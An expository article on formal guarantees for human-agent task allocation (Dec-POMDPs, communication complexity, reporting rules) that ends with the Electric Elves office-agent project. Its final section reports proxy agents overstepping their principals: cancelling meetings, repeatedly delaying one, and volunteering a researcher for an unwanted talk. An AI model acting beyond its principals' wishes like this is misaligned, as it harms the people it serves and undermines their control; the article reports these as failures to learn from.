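# Formal planning guarantees for allocating tasks between human operators and autonomous agents

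## The planning model and what a guarantee promises

Task allocation in a human-agent team means deciding which member does each task and when control passes from one member to another. The human members, called operators, may do tasks themselves, supervise agents, or take over from an agent that is performing poorly. Agents are programs, robots or vehicles that act without step-by-step instruction. To compute an allocation, planning researchers describe the situation in a probabilistic model, choose a score for the team's performance, and search for the plan with the highest expected score.

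A formal guarantee is a proved statement about how a task allocation plan performs. It applies to every situation the planning model allows, including those nobody thought to test, but to nothing outside the model. When the team includes people, much can happen that the model leaves out. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which builds on two simpler models.

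### From one decision-maker to a team

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single decision-maker in an uncertain world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The decision-maker tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards over $h$ steps, where $h$ is called the horizon. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state at each step.

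That works only if the decision-maker knows the state. A robot searching a smoky building doesn't. The partially observable version (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and a second table, $O(o \mid a,s')$, for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. In place of the state, the decision-maker now has a belief: a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and seen. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step,

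$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a,s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose that three tasks in ten are hard and that a sensor reads the difficulty correctly nine times in ten. The belief that a task is hard is 0.3 before a reading and 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, after a "hard" reading. Since a less uncertain belief leads to better choices later, an optimal policy will sometimes use a whole step just to take a reading.

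Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to several decision-makers who each receive their own observations. A Dec-POMDP consists of

- a set of $n$ members;
- a set of states $S$, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state;
- a set of actions for each member, where one action from everybody makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
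- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$, which depend on what all the members do;
- a set of observations for each member, with probabilities $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$ for what they all see;
- one reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ for the whole team;
- a horizon $h$.

A member's local policy maps the history of that member's own observations to an action. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) draws it as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each thing the member might see next. A joint policy $\pi$ is one local policy per member, and its value is the expected total reward, which Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, define as

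$$V_\pi(b_0,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{h-1}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ when chance picks the starting state according to $b_0$ and every member follows $\pi$.

Before the mission, a central planner with the whole model works out all the trees together, and each member then acts on its own tree in the field. A single belief is no longer enough for the team, because each member's best action depends on what the others do, and their actions depend on observations that member hasn't seen. This makes finding an optimal plan far harder than it is for one decision-maker.

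### An operator as one more member

The definition describes a human operator the same way it describes an autonomous agent, by a set of actions, a set of observations and a local policy.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small but complete example. A person and a robot share a floor of twelve cells, with two broken devices and a third that needs maintenance. To repair a broken device, both must stand at it and perform the repair action at the same moment, and the person must already have fetched a component from the toolbox. The robot does the maintenance alone. Even this small problem has 2,304 states: twelve positions each for the person and the robot, two conditions for each of the three devices, and a component in hand or not. The person and the robot have seven actions each, which makes 49 joint actions. The person observes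 only their own cell, including whether the robot is in it, while the robot always knows where the person is. The team earns 100 when everything works and loses 2 for nearly every action.

The model represents capability as probabilities in the two tables. If an operator completes a certain kind of task nine times in ten, the transition table has 0.9 for "done" after "attempt". If an agent's camera misses one victim in five, that rate goes into the observation table. Conditions that change over time, such as fatigue, go into the state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for a drone mission in which the operator steers a camera and the chance of getting a usable image depends on the operator's proficiency, workload and fatigue. To keep the results readable, it sets workload to low or high with equal probability, although in reality workload would depend on how many drones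 the operator is watching. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every operator a proficiency for each type of robot, a cognitive capacity, a level of fatigue that rises with work and falls with rest, and a record of which robot the operator is controlling. Its experiments use up to 16 robots, 6 operators and 112 tasks.

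The model can also represent messages, with sending as an action, receiving as an observation, and an unreliable channel as a probability that the observation never arrives. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) separate messages from actions that change the world, so each team member updates its belief twice per step, first on what it sees and then on what the others send. They assume that every message arrives immediately and intact. Yuan and colleagues allow for loss, delay and expiry. Their reward does not penalize sending a message, but the channel has a fixed budget, so a robot that asks an operator a question gives up a chance to report its own status.

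The operator can also be modelled as part of the environment. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes work in which the operator is a Markov chain, a process with fixed probabilities and no choices, and the drone is an MDP. The product of the two is a single larger MDP, and solving it gives a controller for the drone alone, so the operator doesn't need a plan. But this approach requires an accurate model of the operator's habits, whereas the Dec-POMDP planner chooses the operator's behaviour and relies on the operator to follow it.

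### A task that is easy or hard

A single task can illustrate the model. The task is easy with probability 0.7 and hard with probability 0.3, and only the agent can see which. The agent succeeds with probability 0.95 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one. The operator succeeds with probability 0.9 on either. Success scores 1, and using the operator's time subtracts 0.1 from the score. If both attempt the task, they interfere with each other and it fails.

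Suppose first that they can't communicate. The agent has four local policies, since it can attempt or leave the task in each of the two cases. The operator, who sees nothing, has two. The expected scores of the eight joint policies are:

| The agent attempts | Operator stays out | Operator attempts |
|---|---|---|
| no task | 0 | 0.80 |
| easy tasks only | 0.665 | 0.17 |
| hard tasks only | 0.12 | 0.53 |
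| every task | 0.785 | −0.10 |

The members could not do better by randomising. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) notes from earlier work that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so the best of these eight is optimal. It gives everything to the operator, for a value of 0.80. Leaving everything to the agent comes close, at 0.785. The agent's private knowledge doesn't help here, because whenever the agent acts on what it sees, either some tasks go undone or two members collide over them.

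Now suppose the agent can send a message that hands the task to the operator. The agent keeps the easy tasks and passes on the hard ones, and the operator acts only when asked. This scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905. If each message lowers the score by $c$, and the agent sends one for 30% of tasks, the team scores 0.905 − 0.3$c$, which beats 0.80 as long as $c$ is below 0.35. The agent could instead announce the easy tasks and stay silent on the hard ones. The operator would learn exactly as much, but the messages would lower the score by 0.7$c$, so it is better to use silence for the more common case.

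If the channel is unreliable, so that a handover message arrives with probability $q$ and a task whose message is lost goes undone, the plan scores 0.665 + 0.24$q$ − 0.3$c$. Even if messages are free ($c$ = 0), they must arrive more than 56% of the time for delegation (giving the task to another member) to beat leaving everything to the operator.

### Five kinds of guarantee

The table proves that no joint policy in the model has a higher value than the plan worth 0.80. This is a guarantee of optimal value, the strongest result one can prove about a plan's score. Checking every plan is feasible when there are only eight, but infeasible for most real missions.

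When the optimum is out of reach, a planner can still bound the loss. Koops and colleagues look for a policy $\pi$ together with a number $U$ such that

$$V_\pi(b_0,h) \;\le\; \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}(b_0,h) \;\le\; U.$$

The optimum lies between the policy's value and the upper bound $U$, so the policy can't fall short of it by more than the gap between the two. $U$ is the value of an easier problem in which the team members periodically learn the true state. It is an upper bound because extra information can't lower the best achievable score. On a standard box-pushing test problem with horizons up to 100, the computed policies came within 1% of this bound. Applying the same method to the easy-or-hard task means telling the operator the difficulty with no penalty, which gives an upper bound of 0.905. This bound shows only that the 0.80 plan loses at most 0.105, though the plan is in fact optimal.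 For problems with no final step, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a way to find a solution within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in finite time and memory.

Regret is a guarantee for teams that meet the same kind of problem again and again and have to learn something along the way. It adds up the value lost against a stated benchmark, over $T$ rounds:

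$$\text{regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(V_{\text{benchmark}} - V_t\right).$$

A useful regret bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A team without messages that always left the task to the agent would lose 0.015 per task relative to the best plan, so its regret would reach 15 after a thousand tasks and keep growing linearly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines this kind of regret for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, with a reward that depends on both their actions and on the person's preference in that round. The benchmark matters as much as the bound, because a team can have small regret against a poor benchmark and still perform badly.

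A convergence guarantee concerns the procedure that finds the plan. A common procedure improves one member's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, prove that a method of this type never makes the plan worse and always settles, in a running time that is polynomial in the size of the model. It settles on a plan that no member can improve alone, which they call person-by-person optimal, and this can be far from the best plan. In their illustration, two players score 2 if both choose $a$, 6 if both choose $b$, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing $a$ with probability 0.9, then $a$ is worth 0.8 on average to the first player and $b$ is worth −8.4. The first player therefore switches to always choosing $a$, the second does the same, and their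 score stays at 2.

The easy-or-hard task without messages has the same trap. If the agent attempts everything, the operator does best to stay out, and if the operator stays out, the agent does best to attempt everything. This plan is worth 0.785, and they can reach the plan worth 0.80 only if both change at once. To escape such traps, Sinha and colleagues give high rewards extra weight at the start of the search, then gradually remove it. With this method their two players reach 6, and it did well on their test problems, but they still prove only that it converges to a local optimum.

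Another kind of guarantee ignores the score and sets a minimum probability of meeting a specification, such as "the task gets done" or "the drone never enters the restricted zone". On the easy-or-hard task, the operator alone finishes with probability 0.9, and handing over only the hard tasks raises this to 0.935. If the specification requires 0.92, the operator-alone plan fails it, however heavily the score penalizes messages. With $c$ at 0.5, the handover plan scores only 0.755, so the operator-alone plan has the best score even though it fails the specification. Whoever commissioned the system has to decide which plan is right, since an algorithm can't settle that.

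*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) works with guarantees of this kind. In one case, a drone must keep watching three regions while avoiding restricted zones and enemy drones, and the human strategy on its own violates the specification with probability 0.496. Two methods for repairing that strategy found versions that satisfied the specification. When the required probability changed to 0.9, one of the methods had not finished after an hour.

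### What the guarantees take for granted about the operator

All five kinds of guarantee apply to the model. If the model's numbers are wrong, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion may be false for the actual team. Without messages, giving everything to the operator is optimal because the operator succeeds 90% of the time. If the true rate is 88%, that plan scores 0.78 and the agent alone would have done better. An error of two percentage points in one estimate can therefore reverse the ranking, and few people's success rates are known that precisely.

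Wrong numbers are a familiar problem, and better measurement helps. Three other assumptions about the operator recur throughout this literature and are harder to fix by measuring.

One assumption is shared reward, meaning that every member wants exactly what the team's reward function scores. Pynadath and Tambe include this in their definition of a team, whose members have no private goals. Designers can build this into software, but for a human operator it is a claim about the person's motives. The model can allow for some uncertainty about what the person wants. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) studies a construction game in which a person and a robot build one structure from blocks, and each knows only how it should look from their own side. The person's target view is part of the state, and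 the robot keeps a belief over the possible targets. Reward is still shared, because success means satisfying both views. To update its belief by Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability that the person would make a particular move, or say particular words, under each possible target. The person's decision rule is unknown, so the researchers have to supply an approximation. Any goal left out of the set of possible targets gets zero probability, whatever the person does.

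Another assumption is that all members know the same model, know that the others know it, and so on. Pynadath and Tambe also state this explicitly. The assumption is still usual. In *History Matters* (2026), which studies agents that can either do a task or delegate it, each agent knows everybody's capabilities and costs for the task at hand. In the easy-or-hard task, the operator can take silence to mean "easy" only because the operator knows that the agent sees the difficulty and would have sent a message if the task were hard. An operator who doubts that the agent can see the difficulty will interpret silence differently. You et al. consider the assumption of common expectations typically too strong when one of the collaborators is human.

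The last is adherence: each member, including the operator, carries out its part of the joint policy. In *Socratic*, which presents a software coach for teams with human members, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) use the Dec-POMDP to describe the task but call it unrealistic to expect people to compute and execute such a policy without error. A computed policy may also be too complicated to explain to the person, according to You and colleagues. This difficulty does not arise in the simulations of Yuan and colleagues, because a trained policy also makes the operators' choices of which robot to control and when to rest.

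A plan's score depends on how closely the team follows it. If the operator steps in uninvited on a fraction $p$ of the easy tasks under the handover plan with free messages, the two collide each time, and the score falls to 0.905 − 0.735$p$. Once this happens on more than one easy task in seven, the team would do better to leave everything to the operator. Coordination can also fail when both mean well and share the same model. When messages are free, "I send you the hard ones" and "I announce the easy ones" are both optimal, at 0.905. If the agent follows one convention and the operator follows the other, both attempt every easy task, nobody attempts the hard ones, and the team scores −0.07.

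## How communication changes the cost of an optimal plan

On the easy-or-hard task, a free handover message raises the best possible score from 0.80 to 0.905. Messages can also change how much computation is needed to find the best plan, and this effect can be far larger. Pynadath and Tambe worked out when it occurs, using their 2002 model, the communicative multiagent team decision problem (COM-MTDP), which is a Dec-POMDP with messages added. They built it to evaluate existing theories of teamwork, which prescribed when software agents should inform each other but mostly ignored communication costs. Later researchers extended the model to allocate roles in rescue teams.

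### Messages as separate actions

A COM-MTDP keeps messages apart from domain actions, such as flying or repairing, which change the world. Every step runs in the same order:

1. Each member receives an observation and updates its belief.
2. Each member chooses a message, which may be silence.
3. Everyone receives all the messages and updates again.
4. Each member chooses a domain action.
5. The team collects its reward, and the world moves to its next state.

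A policy therefore has two parts, a communication policy for choosing messages and a domain policy for choosing actions. A belief in this model is the full record of what a member has seen and heard, because Pynadath and Tambe assume that nobody forgets anything. The reward has two parts as well:

$$R(s,\mathbf{a},\boldsymbol{\sigma}) = R_A(s,\mathbf{a}) + R_\Sigma(s,\boldsymbol{\sigma}), \qquad R_\Sigma(s,\boldsymbol{\sigma}) \le 0,$$

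where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ stands for everybody's messages at that step. A message never earns anything by itself. It pays off only if someone acts better for having received it.

The results below still assume that team members have no private goals and that messages arrive instantly and correctly. Pynadath and Tambe call perfect messaging a first step, and note that the update a member makes after an exchange could also represent noise, delay or the mental effort of taking in a message. However, their complexity results hold only if a member can do the update in polynomial time. For an operator, then, a "free" message must take no effort to read and remember, and must also carry no penalty for sending.

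### Four classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description, in the worst case. It deals in yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes "Is there a joint policy worth at least $K$?" Finding the best policy can't be easier than answering this. Four classes come up in team planning, each containing the ones before it:

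- P holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If the time grows with the cube of the size, for instance, doubling the size makes the work eight times as long.
- NP holds the problems where a lucky guesser could write down a solution and check it in polynomial time. Without the luck, the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.
- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It may run for a very long time, since it can use the same memory over and over.
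- NEXP is like NP, but the guesser gets exponential time, so the solution itself can be exponentially long.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class converts efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE. P has been proved to differ from NEXP, so an NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

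The complexity of team planning reaches NEXP because joint policies are so large. If a team has two members, each with two actions and two possible observations, a policy tree for horizon $h$ has $2^h - 1$ nodes. Each node can take either action, so there are $2^{2^h-1}$ different trees. At horizon 3 that is 128 trees per member and 16,384 joint policies. At horizon 5 there are about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ joint policies, and at horizon 10 more than $10^{615}$. Writing down even one joint policy takes exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues show that a nondeterministic algorithm can guess a joint policy and compute its value within exponential time, which places the problem in NEXP.

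But a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Planning for a single decision-maker with partial information also involves an enormous number of policy trees, yet it is only PSPACE-complete.

### Why two members are harder than one

Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to prove that team planning is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP. The solver must cover a square board with tiles, following rules about which types may lie next to or above each other, and one corner must hold a particular type. The puzzle gives the board's side length in binary, so a short description can stand for a vast board. Twenty-one binary digits are enough for a side of about a million squares, or about a trillion squares in all. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

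The proof converts any such puzzle into a planning problem for two members. Each member is shown a randomly chosen square, one bit at a time, without seeing the other's, and then names a tile for it. The team loses points if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles are incompatible. Because neither member knows the other's square, they can be sure of losing nothing only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. A joint policy with value zero therefore exists exactly when a valid tiling exists.

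The conversion has to be efficient, so the planning model can't have a separate state for every pair of squares. Bernstein and colleagues let it store just one bit of each member's address. At the end both members must repeat their addresses, and they lose points if they get a stored bit wrong. Since they don't know which bits the model stored, they have to repeat every bit correctly.

A single planner who saw both squares would find the same game easy, because it could name any two tiles that fit together on those squares without solving the board. The game is hard for the team because each member's answer must fit every answer the other might give, in every situation that neither can rule out.

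In their conference paper, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the planning problem is NEXP-complete for teams of two whose pooled observations leave some doubt about the state. When the pooled observations determine the state, their proof required a third member. The journal version removed that requirement, so the problem is NEXP-complete even with one operator and one agent. The result holds even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

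### What messages and sensors change

Pynadath and Tambe classify team problems by what the members can observe and by what a message costs. In this table of their results, each entry means "complete for this class":

| | Each member can see the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave some doubt | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
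| Messages at any cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

If every member can see the state, messages add nothing and the team can plan with an ordinary MDP. If nobody observes anything, there is nothing to report, and a plan is a fixed list of actions. Messages make a difference in the two middle columns, where members know different things. The easy-or-hard task belongs there because only the agent sees the difficulty, and pooling its observations with the operator's reveals the state.

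Adding a communication channel does not by itself lower a planning problem's complexity class. If messages can have any cost, the class includes problems where a message costs too much ever to be worth sending, and these are as hard as problems with no channel. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding direct or indirect communication also left worst-case complexity unchanged in every narrower family of team problems they studied, including some much easier than the general problem.

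Without free messages, the planning problem is NEXP-complete whether or not the team's pooled observations reveal the state, so better sensors alone don't lower its complexity class. When messages are free, sensors that remove the remaining uncertainty about the state lower the class from PSPACE to P. Switching off all the sensors would also make planning easier, lowering the class from NEXP to NP, but the team would have to act without observations and its expected score would be lower.

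Even a problem in P can be impractical to solve, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, and each added feature of the situation multiplies that number. The repair floor has 2,304 states and 49 joint actions. Adding a second robot that can stand in any of the twelve cells and has seven actions of its own raises these totals to 27,648 states and 343 joint actions.

### Why telling everything is optimal when messages are free

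The lower classes in the bottom row depend on one theorem. Suppose that messages are free and that each member can send its whole observation. Then no communication policy beats telling everything at every step. Pynadath and Tambe prove this by showing that a fully informed team can imitate any other:

1. Take any other pair of communication and domain policies, and call its value $K$. Under these policies members may keep quiet, report selectively or even lie.
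2. Now let every member truthfully report each observation instead. After each exchange, all members hold the same record, which contains everything that anyone has seen.
3. From this record, each member can work out which messages the old policy would have produced. The policies are fixed rules that everybody knows. The first observations determine the first messages, these and the next observations determine the next messages, and so on.
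4. Each member can therefore reconstruct what it would have known under the old policies, and take the action they prescribe for that case.
5. The team now acts exactly as it would have acted before, in every possible course of events. It earns the same reward from its actions, and the extra messages cost nothing, so its value is again $K$.

A team with full reporting can therefore match any alternative, and may do better by using the extra information. On the easy-or-hard task, an operator who hears the difficulty of every task could ignore the reports and do all the work, which scores 0.80, the same as the silent team. Using the reports to divide the work scores 0.905. The handover plan also scores 0.905 when messages are free, so full reporting isn't the only optimal choice.

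Full reporting also makes the team equivalent to a single decision-maker that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Because all members share one record, each can look up the same joint action and carry out its own part. The planning problem is then a POMDP, so one shared belief about the state is enough to plan with. If the pooled observations reveal the state, the POMDP becomes an MDP.

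The imitation argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. When each message lowers the score by $c$, reporting the difficulty of every task scores $0.905 - c$ and the handover plan scores $0.905 - 0.3c$, so reporting everything is not optimal for any $c > 0$. If a message is lost, or the operator skims the reports or forgets some of them, the members' records differ and they can no longer predict each other. If the members' goals differ, one of them may gain by lying.

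### Near-optimal plans are hard to find too

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* that some complexity bounds on coordination hold even when a designer accepts a plan that is provably close to optimal. Sinha and colleagues cite the result as extending the hardness of optimal Dec-POMDP planning to approximate solutions.

Rabinovich and colleagues model a team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a checker with limited computing power questions several provers who want to convince it that a claim is true. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk to each other during the questioning. Team members who plan together and then act on private observations are in much the same position.

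Two-prover protocols can settle any question in NEXP. Provers with a true claim can convince the checker, while provers with a false one usually fail, whatever strategy they choose. This wide gap suggests why approximation doesn't help. If the team's reward depends on convincing the checker, even a rough estimate of the best achievable reward is enough to tell a true claim from a false one, and so to answer questions as hard as any in NEXP.

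These results describe the worst case. Some problems, such as the box-pushing test that Koops and colleagues used, can be much easier, but a designer can't assume that a new delegation problem will be easy.

### Deciding when to report

Many practical systems avoid the full planning problem by having an expert write the domain policy by hand, so the agents only have to decide when to inform each other. Pynadath and Tambe tested several rules for making that decision on a small problem with two helicopters, to see how far the rules fall short of optimal.

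An escort and a transport fly along a straight line to the same destination. An enemy radar stands at one of eight equally likely positions on the way. The escort can destroy the radar when it reaches it. The transport can't, and the team loses the transport if it flies at normal height while the radar is still working, so it flies low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. The escort's only communication decision is whether to report that it has destroyed the radar. At the speeds the model assumes, a report brings the transport to the destination five to nine steps sooner, depending on where the radar stood.

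The transport may also notice on its own that the radar has been destroyed, with probability $\lambda e^{-d(1-\lambda)}$, where $d$ is its distance from the radar and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (it never notices) to 1 (it always does). The team earns a reward for every step a helicopter spends at the destination, and each report subtracts between 0 and 1 from the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe varied both $\lambda$ and this penalty in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 versions of the problem.

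They compared a team that never reports with one that always does, a rule they took from earlier work by Jennings. A third rule came from STEAM, a teamwork system that Tambe had developed. Under this rule the escort reports if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the others miss the event, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the resulting confusion and $C_c$ is the cost of a message. They ran it with a low and a medium value of $C_{mt}$.

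Their own rule, which they call locally optimal, replaces STEAM's fixed numbers with a calculation. At the moment the escort learns that the radar is gone, it compares the team's expected reward with and without a report, over every possible past and future that fits what it has seen. It reports if the gain is at least as large as the cost. The other rules lost this much value relative to the locally optimal one:

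| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of confusion | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of confusion | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting and never reporting perform almost equally on average. Always reporting does worst when messages have a high cost and the transport would probably have noticed without one, while never reporting does worst when messages have a low cost and the transport notices little. STEAM mostly follows whichever of the two is better, but within any one version of the problem it either always reports or never does. The locally optimal rule can decide case by case, which helps because even a high-cost message is worth sending if the transport still has a long way to go.

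Joint intentions, the theory behind Jennings's rule and STEAM, requires a member who learns that the team has reached a goal to make sure that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. In many of the 121 versions, the best local decision was sometimes to leave the transport uninformed. The same trade-off arises when an agent works under an operator. An agent that announces every completed task is following the always-report rule, which is most wasteful when the operator has little attention to spare and can easily see the result.

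The locally optimal rule optimizes a single decision while holding the rest of the plan fixed, so it can miss a better plan. Suppose that on the easy-or-hard task the operator acts only when asked, and that a message costs 0.38. When the agent meets a hard task, attempting it is worth 0.4 and handing it over is worth 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42. Handing over is locally optimal and gives the team an average of 0.791, but the team would average 0.80 if the operator did everything and nobody sent a message.

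Pynadath and Tambe also found the globally optimal policies for the helicopters by searching through every possible policy. In versions where the transport is likely to notice the destruction, the best plan is for the escort to wait one step and report only if the transport is still flying low. The escort can't see the transport's height, but it can infer it from how far the transport has moved. The researchers hadn't built this inference into the model, and it emerged from the search. On average, the globally optimal policies gained the team only 0.011 over the locally optimal rule, and at most 0.120. The search took more than 150 minutes for each version, while the locally optimal rule took less than 5 seconds. These times are for two helicopters and one kind of message, and even the locally optimal calculation grows exponentially with the horizon.

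### Where a guarantee is still affordable

A designer who wants to prove that a delegation plan is exactly optimal needs either a small team with a short planning horizon or nearly free communication. An operator and an agent who share a live display might come close to free communication if the operator can take in everything on it. Even then, the planning problem remains PSPACE-complete unless their combined information fully determines the state.

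Communicating only occasionally can still leave planning difficult. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier planning method for teams whose members share information about the state every $K$ steps. The number of states the method must handle grows doubly exponentially with $K$, so each extra step between exchanges greatly increases the computation required.

Sometimes the environment determines when team members can communicate. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) model teams whose radio link may fail with a probability that depends on where the members are and what they do. Members in contact pool their records and act as one planner, while the others act on what they last knew. A plan can then account for the fact that flying to a certain place will cut a member off. Al-Husseini and colleagues give an exact algorithm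 and apply it to a medical evacuation at sea, with aircraft and boats carrying patients to hospitals. But their model includes the ordinary Dec-POMDP as a special case, so its worst case is at least as hard.

Other researchers reduce the computation needed for planning by restricting the problem or the plan. Goldman and Zilberstein give two algorithms that find optimal plans in polynomial time for certain teams with a definite goal. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) handles large problems in which only the starting state is uncertain and every action and observation has a fixed result. These assumptions suit high-level planning for groups of robots, but they exclude an operator who succeeds nine times in ten.

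Sinha and colleagues restrict the members' memory. With two possible observations and a horizon of ten, a full policy tree has 1,023 nodes. A member with two memory states needs a rule for only four combinations of memory and observation at each step, or forty in all. A plan of that size is also easier to teach to a person. However, the team may lose value by forgetting, and the method still guarantees only a local optimum.

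Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, keep both chance and message costs, and still get close to the optimum for several kinds of team problem in quasi-polynomial time. This means a running time such as $n^{\log n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. Their model alternates between communication and action, much as the COM-MTDP does. The result depends on several conditions, of which three matter most for delegation:

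- Different beliefs about the state must lead to measurably different observations for the team as a whole.
- If one member's actions influence another, the member who feels the effect must know what the first one knew.
- The choice of what to report may depend only on information that everyone already shares, although the report itself can contain private information.

Liu and colleagues show that the problem is in general at least NP-hard without the last two conditions, and they adopt the first because earlier fast algorithms relied on it. The condition about influence is hard to meet in a human-agent team, since an agent rarely knows everything its operator has seen. The condition on reporting is restrictive even on the easy-or-hard task, because it forbids the handover plan, in which the agent sends a message only when it privately sees that a task is hard. The agent would have to report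 the difficulty of every task or of none. Reporting every task beats leaving everything to the operator only if a message costs less than 0.105, whereas the handover plan does so as long as a message costs less than 0.35.

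## The Electric Elves: meetings run by people and software agents

Another way to limit the computation that planning requires is to plan for one agent and one decision at a time, treating everybody else as part of the environment. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute did this in the Electric Elves, a system they built to handle small chores in their own office and ran around the clock from June 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about fifteen agents, including nine personal proxies that each acted for one researcher.

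The builders named every proxy Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Each Friday tracked its researcher's location using a calendar, a GPS device, infrared signals inside the building and activity on the researcher's computer. If the researcher was running late, Friday could move the meeting and notify the other Fridays, which then told their own researchers. It could also bid on its researcher's behalf when a research meeting needed a speaker, and order lunch by fax from a nearby restaurant.

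Friday had difficulty deciding when to ask its researcher for information. It was often unsure where the researcher was or what the researcher intended. The researcher knew, but questions interrupt people, and an unanswered question can keep colleagues waiting. This problem is called adjustable autonomy, and it requires an agent to decide, case by case, how much to decide for itself.

### Learned rules and a five-minute time-out

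*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version learned from examples. Each time a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation, then asked the researcher what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of simple tests on the attributes. One tree was used to choose the action, and the other to determine whether to ask first.

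When the second tree's result was "ask", Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. Colleagues arrived at meetings and wasted their time there, because no word came from the missing person's Friday. The builders therefore added a time-out. If the researcher didn't reply within five minutes, Friday did whatever the first tree recommended. Performance improved, but once the system was running day and night it produced some dramatic failures, of which Scerri and colleagues report four:

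- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalized from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
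- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. It had over-generalized from a few examples, and the time-out then made it act on the result.

More training data might eventually have fixed these faults, but Scerri and colleagues judged that the trees would need a very large amount.

### What a handover is worth

The replacement is a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Each action either hands the decision to someone or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time. If H stands for the human operator, A for the agent and D for a delay, then H(5)A means "ask the operator, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". The strategy HDHA asks the operator, delays the meeting if there is no answer, keeps asking, and finally lets the agent decide. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control decides.

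To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues compute each one's expected utility from four quantities. The first is $Q(t)$, the expected quality of a decision made at time $t$ by whoever has control, counting both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. Next comes $f(t)$, the probability density of a reply at time $t$, so the chance of a reply by time $t$ is $\int_0^t f(u)\,du$. The cost to the team of having waited until $t$ is $W(t)$. A delay costs $C$. Without a delay, the expected utility of strategy $s$ is

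$$EU_s = \int_0^\infty f(t)\,\bigl[Q(t) - W(t)\bigr]\,dt,$$

where $f$ and $Q$ change whenever control changes hands. If the agent makes a delay of $D$ minutes at time $\Delta$, the team pays $C$ at once, and from then on waiting costs build up as if it were $D$ minutes earlier. For any decision after $\Delta$, the expression in brackets becomes

$$Q(t) - W(\Delta) - \bigl[W(t-D) - W(\Delta-D)\bigr] - C.$$

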